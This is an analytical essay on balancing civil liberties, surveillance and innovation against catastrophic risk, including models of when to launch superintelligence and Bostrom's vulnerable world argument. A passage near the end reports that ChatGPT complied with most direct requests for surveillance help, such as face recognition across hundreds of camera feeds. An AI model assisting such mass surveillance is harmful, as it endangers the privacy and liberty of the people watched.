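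A far larger study, *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, 2023), found that fear made people more willing to give up civil liberties. It collected about 550,000 responses in 15 countries during the COVID-19 pandemic. At the start, 77% of respondents were willing to give up some civil liberties, with national figures ranging from 42% in Japan to 83% in China. In an experiment with more than 13,000 people in seven countries, the researchers showed half of them pictures of overwhelmed hospitals and explained how fast the virus could spread. The resulting rise in fear increased people's willingness to sacrifice their own rights by 16 percentage points. When fear rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much people differ, it closed roughly 70% to 80% of the gap in willingness between the average American and the average Chinese respondent.

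Alsan and colleagues also asked how many lives a measure would have to save before people would support it. For tracking everybody, respondents who had not seen the material required an average of 55 lives, and those who had seen it required about 14 fewer. Taken literally, 55 lives at $10 million each are worth $550 million, or less than $2 per person in a country the size of the United States. RAND's respondents wanted £16 just to let other government departments see their passport data. The situations differ, but so large a gap makes it doubtful that people have a stable price for privacy.

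These answers reflected real preferences, since they matched people's willingness to install a contact-tracing app, sign petitions and donate to groups that defend privacy. But information can also shift opinion the other way. In *The Health of Democracies During the Pandemic*, Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues told some of their 8,206 respondents in five Western democracies how China and South Korea had infringed civil liberties to contain the virus. Those respondents became less willing to give up rights and more worried about losing them permanently.

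In every country, people with less income or education were less willing to sacrifice rights than better-off people. Black Americans were also less willing, even though the virus hit them especially hard. Alsan and colleagues suggest that people who cannot lobby or donate depend more on ordinary democratic freedoms. In a 2020 working paper, they also report the same reluctance among people who had lived under communist regimes. These people may know more than others about what a government can do with its powers.

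Alsan and colleagues model each person as giving up a right when the perceived danger exceeds a personal threshold. They do not separate a rise in perceived danger from a fall in the threshold. If only the perceived danger rises, people value their liberty as much as before and are responding sensibly to new information. If the threshold falls, a government that consults the public during an emergency will find people placing an unusually low value on liberty, which they may regret later. Surveying the same people before, during and after a crisis would help distinguish the two.

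### What people stop reading

In June 2013 newspapers began to publish documents from Edward Snowden, a US National Security Agency contractor, that showed how much internet traffic the agency was collecting. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney used the disclosures to test whether awareness of surveillance stops people from reading about sensitive subjects. He looked at visits to Wikipedia articles on 48 topics that the US Department of Homeland Security tracks on social media, such as al-Qaeda and dirty bombs. His data covered 32 months around the first disclosures, according to Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified*.

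Pacific Standard's *The Chilling Effect Is Real* puts the fall in traffic to articles about terrorism at almost 30%, while Common Dreams (2016) gives 20%, probably because the figures compare different periods. The Standard reports that visits to a "safer" group of articles, about American security forces, fell much less. Citizen Lab, where Penney was a fellow, notes in *Chilling Effects* (2016) that the drop was larger for the topics that people rated most sensitive. Both comparisons suggest that people were afraid to read about terrorism, rather than just less interested in it.

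Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker had earlier studied Google searches in the United States and ten other countries. The Standard reports a 5% fall in sensitive searches immediately after June 2013. A search engine and an encyclopedia attract different users, so the smaller number does not contradict Penney's finding, but it is a reason not to apply his percentage to the whole internet.

Unlike surveys, these studies record what people did, but they cannot show who stopped reading, or why a particular person did. Some of the missing readers may have switched to tools that hide their identity, and a few may have been people the government would have been glad to deter. The studies also measure a reaction to news about surveillance. The agency had been collecting data for years, but hardly anyone knew, so people didn't change their habits. A secret programme has no chilling effect until somebody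 reveals it, although it may do more harm in other ways because nobody can object to it.

Estimating the harm from the lost visits would require a further judgement about how much each visit mattered. A teenager who decides against looking up dirty bombs loses a few minutes' entertainment, but a voter who stops reading about terrorism may be less able to judge the government's response to it, which would harm other voters too.

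### Which gains and harms should count?

Macnish and Thomsen disagree about what should go into the calculation, even when everybody agrees on the numbers. Macnish would count all the foreseeable harms of surveillance, but only the benefits connected with the reason for it. He takes this rule from the ethics of war, in which a country may not justify killing people by pointing out that the war will revive its economy. In 2008, for example, the council of Poole, an English town, spent two weeks following a family to find out whether they really lived near an oversubscribed school. Macnish would count the benefits of catching cheats and protecting the honest families whose places they take, but not the jobs the operation created.

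Macnish gives less weight to harm suffered by somebody who has given the police good reason for suspicion. Listening to a bomb-maker's phone calls invades her privacy, but she bears some responsibility for that. Harm to people who have given no such reason needs a separate justification. The authorities must not aim at it, must have a serious enough reason to risk it and must try to limit it. When it is unclear whether the benefits outweigh the harms, he would presume that the surveillance is disproportionate.

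Thomsen would count every good and bad effect of surveillance, compared with what would have happened without it. The surveillance is proportionate if the good effects at least equal the bad ones. Suppose a register of DNA buyers does 100 units of harm, prevents attacks worth 80 and happens to give suppliers market data worth 30. Thomsen would count 110 units of good against 100 of harm, so the register would pass. Macnish would leave out the market data, so the register would fail by 80 to 100. If it instead prevented attacks worth 105, give or take 20, an official who followed Thomsen could go ahead, while one who followed Macnish would wait for clearer evidence.

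Thomsen points out that Macnish has no general rule for which benefits count, as Macnish admits. Excluded benefits also seem able to break ties. If a country could justly fight either of two wars, and only one would also lift its people out of poverty, that looks like a reason to choose it. Macnish worries that if every benefit counted, a watcher's voyeuristic pleasure could help justify spying. Thomsen replies that one can deny that such pleasure has any value. He also finds the presumption against surveillance too cautious, because the people surveillance would save are as real as those it harms.

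Macnish's rule is more useful against claims of catastrophe than these objections suggest. He imagines police who want to watch a burglar and add, without evidence, that the man might also be a terrorist. Thomsen could give that possibility a low probability, but if the imagined attack is bad enough, even a low probability would justify the surveillance. Macnish's rule prevents this by requiring evidence before a benefit counts at all. The presumption against surveillance is harder to defend when the danger is a catastrophe, since wrongly doing nothing may then be the worse mistake.

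Thomsen's final test is stricter than his basic formula. He imagines police who want cameras in all of a city's public spaces to catch a serial killer, although they could catch the killer by following a few suspects. Installing the cameras might do more good than harm and still be wrong, because the alternative is much better. He therefore compares a measure with every other way of pursuing the same good, which combines the courts' necessity and balancing steps.

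### One group's liberty for another's safety

All these calculations add up gains and losses across different people. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objected to this in *Security and Liberty: The Image of Balance* (2003). After September 2001, most citizens gave up very little liberty while a minority, mainly Muslims and immigrants, lost a great deal, but politicians spoke as if each citizen were giving up some liberty in return for more safety.

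Suppose a country of a million people detains 1,000 members of a minority without trial for a year, and this saves ten lives. At €7 million a life, the benefit is €70 million, or €70 a person. If each detainee's loss is worth €50,000, the cost is €50 million. The average net gain is therefore €20 a person, but each detainee loses €49,930 while everyone else gains €70. Most of the Harvard students who could save an hour by having airlines search other people were making this kind of choice.

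The objection is weaker when a measure burdens everyone, as an identity check for all DNA buyers roughly does, and when the danger threatens everyone, as a pandemic that could kill the detainees too would. But even universal monitoring rarely burdens people equally, because false alarms and hostile officials affect some groups more than others. A government that uses averages should at least publish each group's gains and losses alongside them, and compensate those who lose.

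In *The Unbalanced Imagery of Anti-Terrorism Policy*, Macdonald (2009) criticises another assumption behind the image of balance, that more safety always requires giving up some liberty. Posner and other American legal scholars assume this, and Viscusi and Zeckhauser draw the relationship as a curve. Macdonald points to the roughly nine million shipping containers that entered the United States in 2004, about 95% of them without inspection. Opening more of them would have made people safer without restricting civil liberties, though it would have taken money and time.

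### Rights as limits, and when they might give way

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that rights are "side constraints", limits on what anybody may do to a person, whatever the purpose. Suppose the police could prevent ten kidnappings by locking up one innocent man. They should do it if the goal is to minimize rights violations, but a side constraint forbids it, even though more people will then suffer. Nozick reasoned that one person may accept some pain now for a greater benefit later, but society consists of separate people, and a benefit to the others does not compensate the man who is locked up.

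Ronald Dworkin made a similar point in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) when he called rights "trumps". If the state could override a right whenever this did slightly more good than harm, having the right would make no difference. On this view, a survey can show how much people mind a restriction, but not that the state is entitled to impose it. The 77% who would give up liberties during a pandemic can waive their own rights but not those of the other 23%.

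Defenders of balancing reply that the victims of an attack have rights too. Macdonald observes that this requires a theory of what to do when rights conflict, which the image of balance does not provide. Nozick's answer for attacks is that the terrorist violates the victims' rights, and the state does not violate them by refusing to lock up an innocent man. But this answer is harsh when the state could have saved millions of people.

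Neither philosopher ruled out exceptions for catastrophes. Nozick wrote that he hoped largely to avoid the question of whether side constraints give way to prevent "catastrophic moral horror". Dworkin allowed the state to override a right to prevent a catastrophe or secure a clear and major public benefit. Many philosophers hold a threshold view, on which a right holds against ordinary benefits but yields once enough lives are at stake. In a well-known example from *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer thought that the threat of a Nazi victory was a "supreme emergency", in which Britain could do otherwise forbidden things, including deliberately harming innocent people.

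The threshold is hard to place. If the state may torture one person to save 1,000 lives but not 999, one more person in danger makes torture permissible, and it is hard to see why. Thomsen (2020), in *An Unexceptional Theory of Morally Proportional Surveillance in Exceptional Circumstances*, shows that a similar problem arises for surveillance if an emergency relaxes the proportionality test. In his example, the good must normally be at least twice the harm, but only about one and a half times once the danger reaches 100 units.

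| Harm that surveillance averts | Harm that it does | Ratio | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 60 | 1.5 | Disproportionate |
| 99 | 50 | 1.98 | Disproportionate |
| 100 | 66 | 1.52 | Proportionate |

The people in the middle row could reasonably complain that the rule forbids surveillance, which would have protected them almost as much as the people in the last row, with a much smaller loss of liberty. The verdict also depends on how officials group the dangers. Two separate threats of 75 units each fall below the threshold, but if officials describe them as one threat of 150, the easier test applies. Thomsen concludes that the same test should apply at all times and that an emergency should change only the size of the numbers.

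A defender of thresholds could remove the sudden jump by lowering the required ratio gradually, from 2 when the stakes are close to zero to 1.5 when they reach 100. The middle row would then pass, since it would need a ratio of only about 1.5, and the first row would narrowly fail. This does not solve the problem of grouping or show why the ratio should start at 2. But the law draws many lines that could be somewhat higher or lower, such as speed limits and the voting age, and Macnish makes a similar point about proportionality when he says that people can tell day from night despite twilight.

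For catastrophes that may never happen, anyone who holds a threshold view must also decide whether to count certain deaths or expected ones. Suppose the state may violate a right when 1,000 lives are at stake, and a violation would remove a 1-in-1,000 chance that five million people die. The violation saves 5,000 lives in expectation, five times the threshold. But there is a 99.9% chance that nobody would have died anyway, in which case the violation saves no one.

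## What does delayed or prevented innovation cost?

Lost innovation, like lost liberty, is hard to quantify, and the people it harms often never find out. A patient who dies because a drug arrived two years late usually doesn't know it could have come sooner.

A rule can hold back innovation by imposing compliance costs, which are what companies spend on staff, tests and paperwork. It can delay a product or prevent anyone from ever developing it. It can also lead scientists to work on something else.

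Suppose a new drug would save 1,000 lives a year. If extra testing delays it by two years, 2,000 people die who would have lived, but later patients lose nothing. If the company gives up and nobody else develops the drug for 20 years, the loss is 20,000 lives. If its scientists switch to another drug that saves 800 lives a year, the loss is 200 lives a year. An analyst who adds up only compliance costs will miss these deaths and understate the harm a rule does. Treating every abandoned project as a total loss will overstate it, because the scientists may move to other useful work.

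### Why irreversible harm makes waiting worthwhile

Suppose a technology would bring a country €15 billion in its first year and much more later, but has a 10% chance of doing permanent harm worth €200 billion. Researchers will know within a year whether it is dangerous. Waiting gives up €15 billion and avoids an expected loss of €20 billion, so the country should wait, even though adopting the technology immediately would probably do no harm. If the country could repair the harm for €20 billion, waiting would avoid an expected loss of only €2 billion, so the country should adopt the technology immediately.

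Waiting is useful only if people learn something in the meantime. If the researchers know no more after a year, the country faces the same risk and has lost €15 billion.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models a technology that could raise productivity in many sectors but might also do serious harm through misuse. Because society learns about the danger over time, the best policy is usually to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster as evidence of its safety builds up. In the model, unregulated companies adopt it too fast because other people bear part of the harm. Paradoxically, if the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

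According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, Acemoglu and Lensman tentatively favour a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions on its use in particular sectors. A uniform rule for all sectors would help, but is generally not enough. Restrictions by sector make sense if mistakes are easier to undo in some sectors than in others. A shop can stop using a faulty chatbot in an afternoon, but an electricity company that has rebuilt its network around AI can't remove it that quickly. If people discover a technology's dangers mainly by using it, a general delay also postpones the evidence of those dangers, and early use in places like the shop is better than no use anywhere.

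### Superintelligence and the people who die waiting

Delaying a beneficial innovation does irreversible harm of its own, because some people die before the benefits arrive. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) applies this argument to AI that far surpasses human abilities. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence under human control could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

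In his simplest model, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the probability that launching superintelligence kills everybody at once. A launch raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below 97%. The general formula is

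*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of life before and after. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

A 97% risk is the point at which expected years of life break even. Replying to readers' comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that it would be highly misleading to call such a risk acceptable based on this model, which ignores how the gains are distributed and whether a person's thousandth year is worth as much as their fiftieth.

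The later models allow for waiting while researchers make the technology safer. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting one year lowers the risk to 18%, so the chance of surviving the launch rises from 80% to 82%, a relative improvement of 2.5%. But Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, with 2.5% dying in each year of waiting. The gain and the loss almost cancel out, and the best delay is only eight months.

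The table gives the best delay in representative cases. Discounting by 3% a year makes the distant centuries of a very long life count for less, so there is less reason to hurry. If life after the launch is also twice as good, there is again more reason to hurry.

| Risk at the start | Share of risk removed per year | Best delay, all years count equally | With 3% discounting | With discounting, and life twice as good after launch |
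|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None | None |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | None |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 50% | 1% | None | 29 years | None |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 80% | 1% | 14 years | 76 years | 27 years |

Long delays are best when the risk starts high and falls slowly. If the risk falls fast, the safety work is soon done, and if it hardly falls, waiting achieves little. Even when a short delay is best, the launch can still be very dangerous. If all years count equally and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%, whether it started at 20% or 80%.

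These results depend on a death rate that is too high for the near future. They assume a constant 2.5% a year, which gives the right average lifespan. But only about 0.8% of the world's population dies each year (about 62 million people, or 170,000 a day), because most people are still far from old age. At 0.8%, the best delay in the 20% case is about ten years instead of eight months, and the risk at launch falls to 6% or 7%. Bostrom's death rate could be right only if other disasters were likely to kill more than 100 million people a year.

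In a more detailed model, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes much faster once researchers have the finished system to study. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the next year, and then much more slowly. With a starting risk of 20% or 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years, which roughly halves the risk. He therefore advises developing the technology quickly and pausing just before releasing it. He stresses that the models alone do not support any particular policy, since a badly designed pause could drive the work into secret or military programmes, or become permanent.

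People would also lose much less by waiting if medicine could slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts this and shows that such medicine would lengthen the best delay, but one reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objects that he never estimates how likely it is. Bostrom replies that progress on ageing has been slow, though less advanced AI might speed it up. If it does, people would lose much less than 1,400 years of life each under a rule that delays superintelligence but allows medical AI.

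### Future people, consent and distribution

All these models count only people who are alive now. The mathematician Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that this leaves out things many living people care about, including later generations. He suspects that an ordinary person, offered a thousand years of life in return for even a 1% chance that everyone dies in 2030, would think the question mad. Bostrom argues that concern for family roughly cancels out, because some people want to wait for their grandchildren's sake and others want to hurry for their parents'. That argument does not cover concern for people who have not been born.

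Even a little concern for future generations changes the results. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran the model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay rose from eight months to 11 years. Waiting that long would reduce the risk at launch to about 6%, and people could still expect about 1,008 years of life, instead of 1,120.

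Häggström also asks who may take such a gamble on behalf of everyone else. He thinks that requiring every person's consent would amount to a ban, so he proposes requiring the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. This is better than leaving the choice to a few companies, but as Nozick and Dworkin would point out, a majority cannot waive the rights of people who vote no. It is also not obvious why only a launch should need consent, since a long delay decides the fate of people who are old or ill now, and they might vote differently from everyone else.

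The gains might also go to very few people. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived for 1,400 years, average life expectancy would rise by about four hours. Another reader points out that the simple model gives the same result for a 97% chance that everybody dies as for a policy that certainly kills 97% of people and gives the rest 1,400 years each. Hardly anyone would accept the second. Bostrom replies that deliberately killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that many people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. Both replies are reasonable, but they depend on moral considerations that a count of life-years omits.

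### Growth against extinction

If the benefit of AI is wealth rather than longer life, much less risk is worth taking. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones imagines that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction in each year that it runs. A planner can switch it off at any time and keep the wealth it has created. One more year of AI is worthwhile as long as

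growth rate > yearly risk × value of a year of life

where the value of a year of life is expressed in years of consumption. Jones starts it at 6, so the right-hand side is 6% and the planner lets AI run. As people grow richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to what they consume in it, and once its value reaches 10, the planner should stop.

How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, which here measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. At a risk aversion of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction. Above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before.

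| Risk aversion | Years that AI runs | Consumption at the end, as a multiple of today's | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2% |

Growiec and Prettner's model has a similar dividing line, because welfare approaches a ceiling only when risk aversion is above 1. Economists often use values between 1 and 3, so people who agree on every fact about AI could still disagree about whether a 2% or 33% risk is worth taking.

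Jones finds that planners accept much greater risks if AI also saves lives. Suppose AI halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, and people discount future years at 1%. The discounted value of a life then rises from 50 years to about 67. Three-quarters of 67 is 50, so people would break even at a 25% risk of extinction even if AI made them no richer. Extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra income does, which is also why Bostrom reaches such high limits. His results change only modestly when he uses a typical estimate from health economics of how much the value of extra years declines. The same estimate would lower the 97% in his simple model to about 93%.

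The case for accepting a serious risk from AI therefore depends mainly on how much AI would improve health. Faster growth alone justifies accepting it only if people are unusually tolerant of risk. Both models also assume that a planner can switch AI off whenever the danger becomes too great. That option may not exist, and a planner who had it would already have solved much of the safety problem.

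### When faster growth lowers the risk

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that speeding up technology across the board usually lowers the chance that a man-made existential catastrophe ever happens, even if it raises the risk in the short run.

They give two reasons. First, society spends less time at each dangerous level of technology if it advances faster. If a period carries a 0.1% risk each year, the total risk is 9.5% if the period lasts 100 years and 4.9% if it lasts 50. Second, richer societies are willing to give up more for safety, as they have done with air pollution, so faster growth leads people to spend heavily on protection sooner.

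Trammell and Aschenbrenner make exceptions for extreme failures of policy and for cases where the acceleration itself creates the danger. The second exception may well apply to AI. If the danger comes from inventing a technology rather than from each year of living with it, inventing it sooner does not shorten anyone's exposure and leaves less time to prepare. Their argument also concerns growth in all sectors at once, whereas a rule for AI changes the speed of one technology relative to the others.

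That case requires comparing the risk from AI with the other risks that AI might remove. According to McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, delaying superintelligence tends to lower the total risk if AI is dangerous compared with everything else, and to raise it if AI is the smaller danger. GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, quantified this comparison in *Differential technological development*. Its model uses median estimates from a conference on catastrophic risk: a 19% chance of human extinction by 2100, including 5 percentage points from AI. It assumes that safe advanced AI would almost eliminate the other 14 points.

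If AI then arrived five years sooner, people would be exposed to the other dangers for five fewer years, lowering the total risk by 0.8 percentage points. Hurrying would be a mistake if it raised the risk from AI by more than about a sixth, from 5% to 5.8%. It could easily do so if those five years would have gone into safety research. In Bostrom's middle case, where the risk falls by a tenth each year, five years of work would remove about 40% of it.

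### What drug and nuclear rules have cost

The best-known attempt to measure lost innovation concerns American drugs. Companies had needed to show that new drugs were safe since 1938, and in 1962 Congress also required proof that they worked. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman found that new drugs fell from about 42 a year in 1951–62 to about 16 a year in 1963–70. He estimated that patients lost more from the missing drugs than they saved by no longer buying useless ones, and that the net loss was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on all their drug spending.

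Critics replied that new drugs had already been getting rarer before 1962, and that they also got rarer in countries without the law. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978) therefore compared the United States with Britain. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the United States would otherwise have had the same decline as Britain, the American rules roughly doubled the research cost of each new drug. This is a large effect, but it explains only part of the decline that Peltzman attributed to the rules.

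Counting drugs also gives a useless pill the same weight as a cure. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed drugs that had come onto the market before 1962, it found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, so some of the innovation the law prevented was worth nothing to patients. The thalidomide case, which supporters of the law often cite, is weak evidence for the requirement that Peltzman criticised. The sedative caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children, mostly in Europe, but an FDA reviewer had kept it off the American market under the older safety rules.

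In 1992 Congress sped up drug approval by letting the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers in return for meeting deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimate that earlier access to drugs saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs that the agency later withdrew as unsafe led to the loss of at most 56,000. Most of the gain came from paying for more staff rather than from lowering the standard of proof. However, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues (2008) found that drugs the agency approved just before a deadline were more likely to cause safety problems later.

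A single standard of proof can also be too strict for some diseases and too lax for others. The usual limit on the risk of approving a useless drug is 2.5%. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculate that a limit of about 25% would be better for patients with pancreatic cancer, which kills most of them quickly, and a little over 1% for patients with prostate cancer.

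In *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (2013), Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimate that nuclear plants prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009 by replacing fossil fuels. For comparison, a group of UN agencies expected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the people most exposed to radiation from the Chernobyl accident. If safety rules kept many more plants from being built, they may have led to more deaths than they prevented.

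It is hard to establish how many plants the rules prevented. Regulation is a plausible cause of the steep rise in American construction costs in the 1970s and 1980s, but Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) attribute over half the increase between 1976 and 1987 to factors outside the reactor hardware, such as the supervision of workers. The cost of the containment building more than doubled by 2017, and safety rules explain only part of that. Demand for electricity was also growing more slowly than utilities had forecast. Critics of Kharecha and Hansen, including Benjamin Sovacool, argue that without nuclear power, countries might have saved energy or developed renewables instead of burning more coal.

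Closing working plants gives clearer evidence because the money to build them has already been spent. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima, Germany shut down more than half of its nuclear capacity within a few years. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha (2022) compared how its power stations ran with how they would probably have run without the closures. Coal plants and imports filled most of the gap, at a cost to society of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mainly from deaths caused by air pollution. They conclude that the closures could have been worth this cost only if nuclear accidents were far more likely or more costly than the evidence suggests.

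### What digital rules cost companies

Measurements for AI rules are scarcer, and many of the figures in the debate are forecasts. In 2021 the European Commission expected that complying with its proposed AI Act would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical €170,000 high-risk system. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed the law, predicted that it would cost €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's supporting study objected that the think tank had applied their highest estimate, a 17% increase in costs, to AI spending in general, when they had meant it only for high-risk systems at companies that did not yet meet any of the requirements.

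A rule's design can matter as much as whether the rule exists. In 2025 California's privacy agency narrowed its draft rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits, and its estimate of their first-year cost fell from about $3.5 billion to about $1.2 billion.

There is more evidence on the EU's data-protection law, which took effect in 2018. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's store then disappeared and the number of new apps fell by half. Mert Demirer and colleagues (2024) found that European companies stored 26% less data than comparable American ones. Neither figure measures a net loss, because the law was meant to get rid of some of those apps and stored data. But surveys of compliance spending would miss the loss of apps that were never created, because their would-be developers had nothing to bring into compliance.

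Companies can also drop a product because of how the rules might change. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that patents on new medical implants fell by about 35% after American suppliers of implant materials faced a sudden rise in the risk of lawsuits in the 1990s. Uncertainty about the rules may also harm innovation at AI companies more than the rules themselves do.

### Slowing dangerous work and speeding up protective work

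A government can reduce the cost of delay through differential technological development, which means slowing technologies that increase a risk while speeding up those that reduce it. McAleese recommends this approach because it helps whether the greater danger comes from AI or from something else.

Suppose a technique that makes viruses easier to engineer will be ready in five years, and vaccines that can stop such viruses in ten. The technique also has medical uses worth €4 billion a year. Holding it back until the vaccines are ready would forgo five years of benefits, worth €20 billion. If €3 billion of extra research brings the vaccines forward by three years, the government has to hold the technique back for only two, and the total cost falls to €11 billion.

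Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues (2022) distinguish several kinds of protective technology. Some make a dangerous technology safer, as better control methods do for AI. Others defend against its misuse, as vaccines do, and still others replace it, as solar power replaces coal. Grants and prizes can encourage most of these without restricting anyone's freedom.

General improvements to science need less caution. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) weighs the benefits of faster science against the chance that it leads to deadlier biological weapons. It finds only weak evidence that faster science makes extinction much more likely, and recommends treating faster science and lower risk as separate goals. For example, a reform that gets all researchers their grants sooner could go ahead while a regulator deals with the few dangerous lines of work. According to the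 study, this conclusion could be wrong if new technologies turn out to be dangerous enough.

But many technologies are hard to classify. An AI model that designs vaccines may also help to design viruses, and a method that makes AI follow instructions more reliably makes it safer but also easier to sell, which attracts more investment in powerful systems. And if Bostrom is right that researchers learn most about an AI system's dangers by studying the finished system, much of the protective work cannot be done before the system exists. A government could still fund the researchers in advance and delay the system's release until they have tested it.

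## Could the risk of catastrophe justify mass surveillance?

Slowing dangerous research only delays its discoveries. If one laboratory holds back a discovery, another may make it a few years later, and then everybody can learn it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what governments would need to be able to do if such a discovery made mass destruction easy.

Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far they have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may also hold a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew what a bomb would require. It turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. If it had needed only glass, metal and a battery, hundreds of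 people might each have destroyed a city.

The argument for surveillance has five steps:

1. Some future technology may let one person, or a small group, do enough damage to devastate civilisation, alone or together with others who act independently.
2. A few of the many people able to use it will want to, and no punishment will deter them.
3. States will be unable to keep the knowledge and the ingredients from those few, or to limit the damage afterwards.
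4. Only preventive policing, which means watching people closely enough to stop a destructive act before anyone carries it out, could then save civilisation.
5. A single country that refused to watch its citizens could endanger all the others, so some global authority would have to make every state take part.

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. That is a global catastrophe but not necessarily an existential one. He leaves open whether the urn holds a black ball, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't.

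### Universal monitoring and its price

Bostrom illustrates the fourth step with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck (the Orwellian name is deliberate). The tag's cameras and microphones send encrypted video and sound to computers, where AI classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, an officer watches the feed and may question the wearer or send the police. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until investigators need them, and both people and AI monitor the officers for abuse.

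If the yearly cost fell to about $140 a person, monitoring all of today's 8.2 billion people would cost about $1.15 trillion a year, less than 1% of world output. The $140 is an example rather than a forecast, but AI is making such systems easier to build. In tests for *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026), ChatGPT complied with 33 of 55 direct requests for help with surveillance. One request was for a system to recognise faces in 500 camera feeds at once.

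Bostrom thinks the system, at $140 a person, would probably pay for itself by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes. But that saving depends on using the tags against everyday crime, and opponents of surveillance fear this expansion from preventing catastrophes to other purposes.

He concludes that a general ability to survive black balls would require both extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance, but he does not recommend the tags. His conclusion is a reason to develop such policing and governance, and its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that his hypothesis is true. He says almost nothing about the strength of the reasons against them, and he "offers no judgment about the overall balance". Critics therefore overstate his claim when they write that he wants everybody under surveillance, or that he thinks even a small chance of a black ball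 requires it. They can still dispute his view that nothing less would give general protection.

### A thousand innocent people for every plotter

A surveillance system that searches for very rare plotters mostly flags innocent people. Suppose a country of 300 million people contains 300 plotters, and its software flags 99% of plotters and only 0.1% of innocent people. It would flag 297 plotters and about 300,000 innocent people, or roughly 1,000 innocent people for every plotter.

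Bostrom predicts that after the ruin of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. To reach that ratio, the software could flag at most 29,700 innocent people, a tenth as many as in the example. Its error rate would have to be about 1 in 10,000. Bostrom's figure fits another policy he mentions, jailing anyone with a more than 1% chance of attempting to destroy a city. If each prisoner has exactly a 1% chance, there are 99 innocent prisoners for every plotter.

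The rarer plotters are, the more accurate the software has to be.

| Plotters among 300 million people | Innocent people flagged per plotter caught, at a 0.1% error rate | Error rate needed for 100 to one |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1,010 | 1 in 10,100 |
| 30 | 10,100 | 1 in 101,000 |
| 3 | 101,000 | 1 in 1,010,000 |

These figures are for a single search, but a tag searches every day. If the software wrongly flags 0.1% of people each day, it produces about 110 million false alarms a year, and the average person hears from an officer about once every three years. People might put up with that if the officer only asks a question, but they could not accept being arrested each time.

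A second check greatly reduces the number of false alarms. If officers clear 99% of the innocent people and keep 99% of the plotters, about 3,000 innocent people and 294 plotters remain, or about ten innocent people for each plotter. This assumes that the officers and the software make unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful, because an amateur chemist flagged by the software may also look suspicious to an officer. Bostrom also suggests milder treatment for people who remain under suspicion. The state could bar them from buying the necessary equipment, or make only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear tags.

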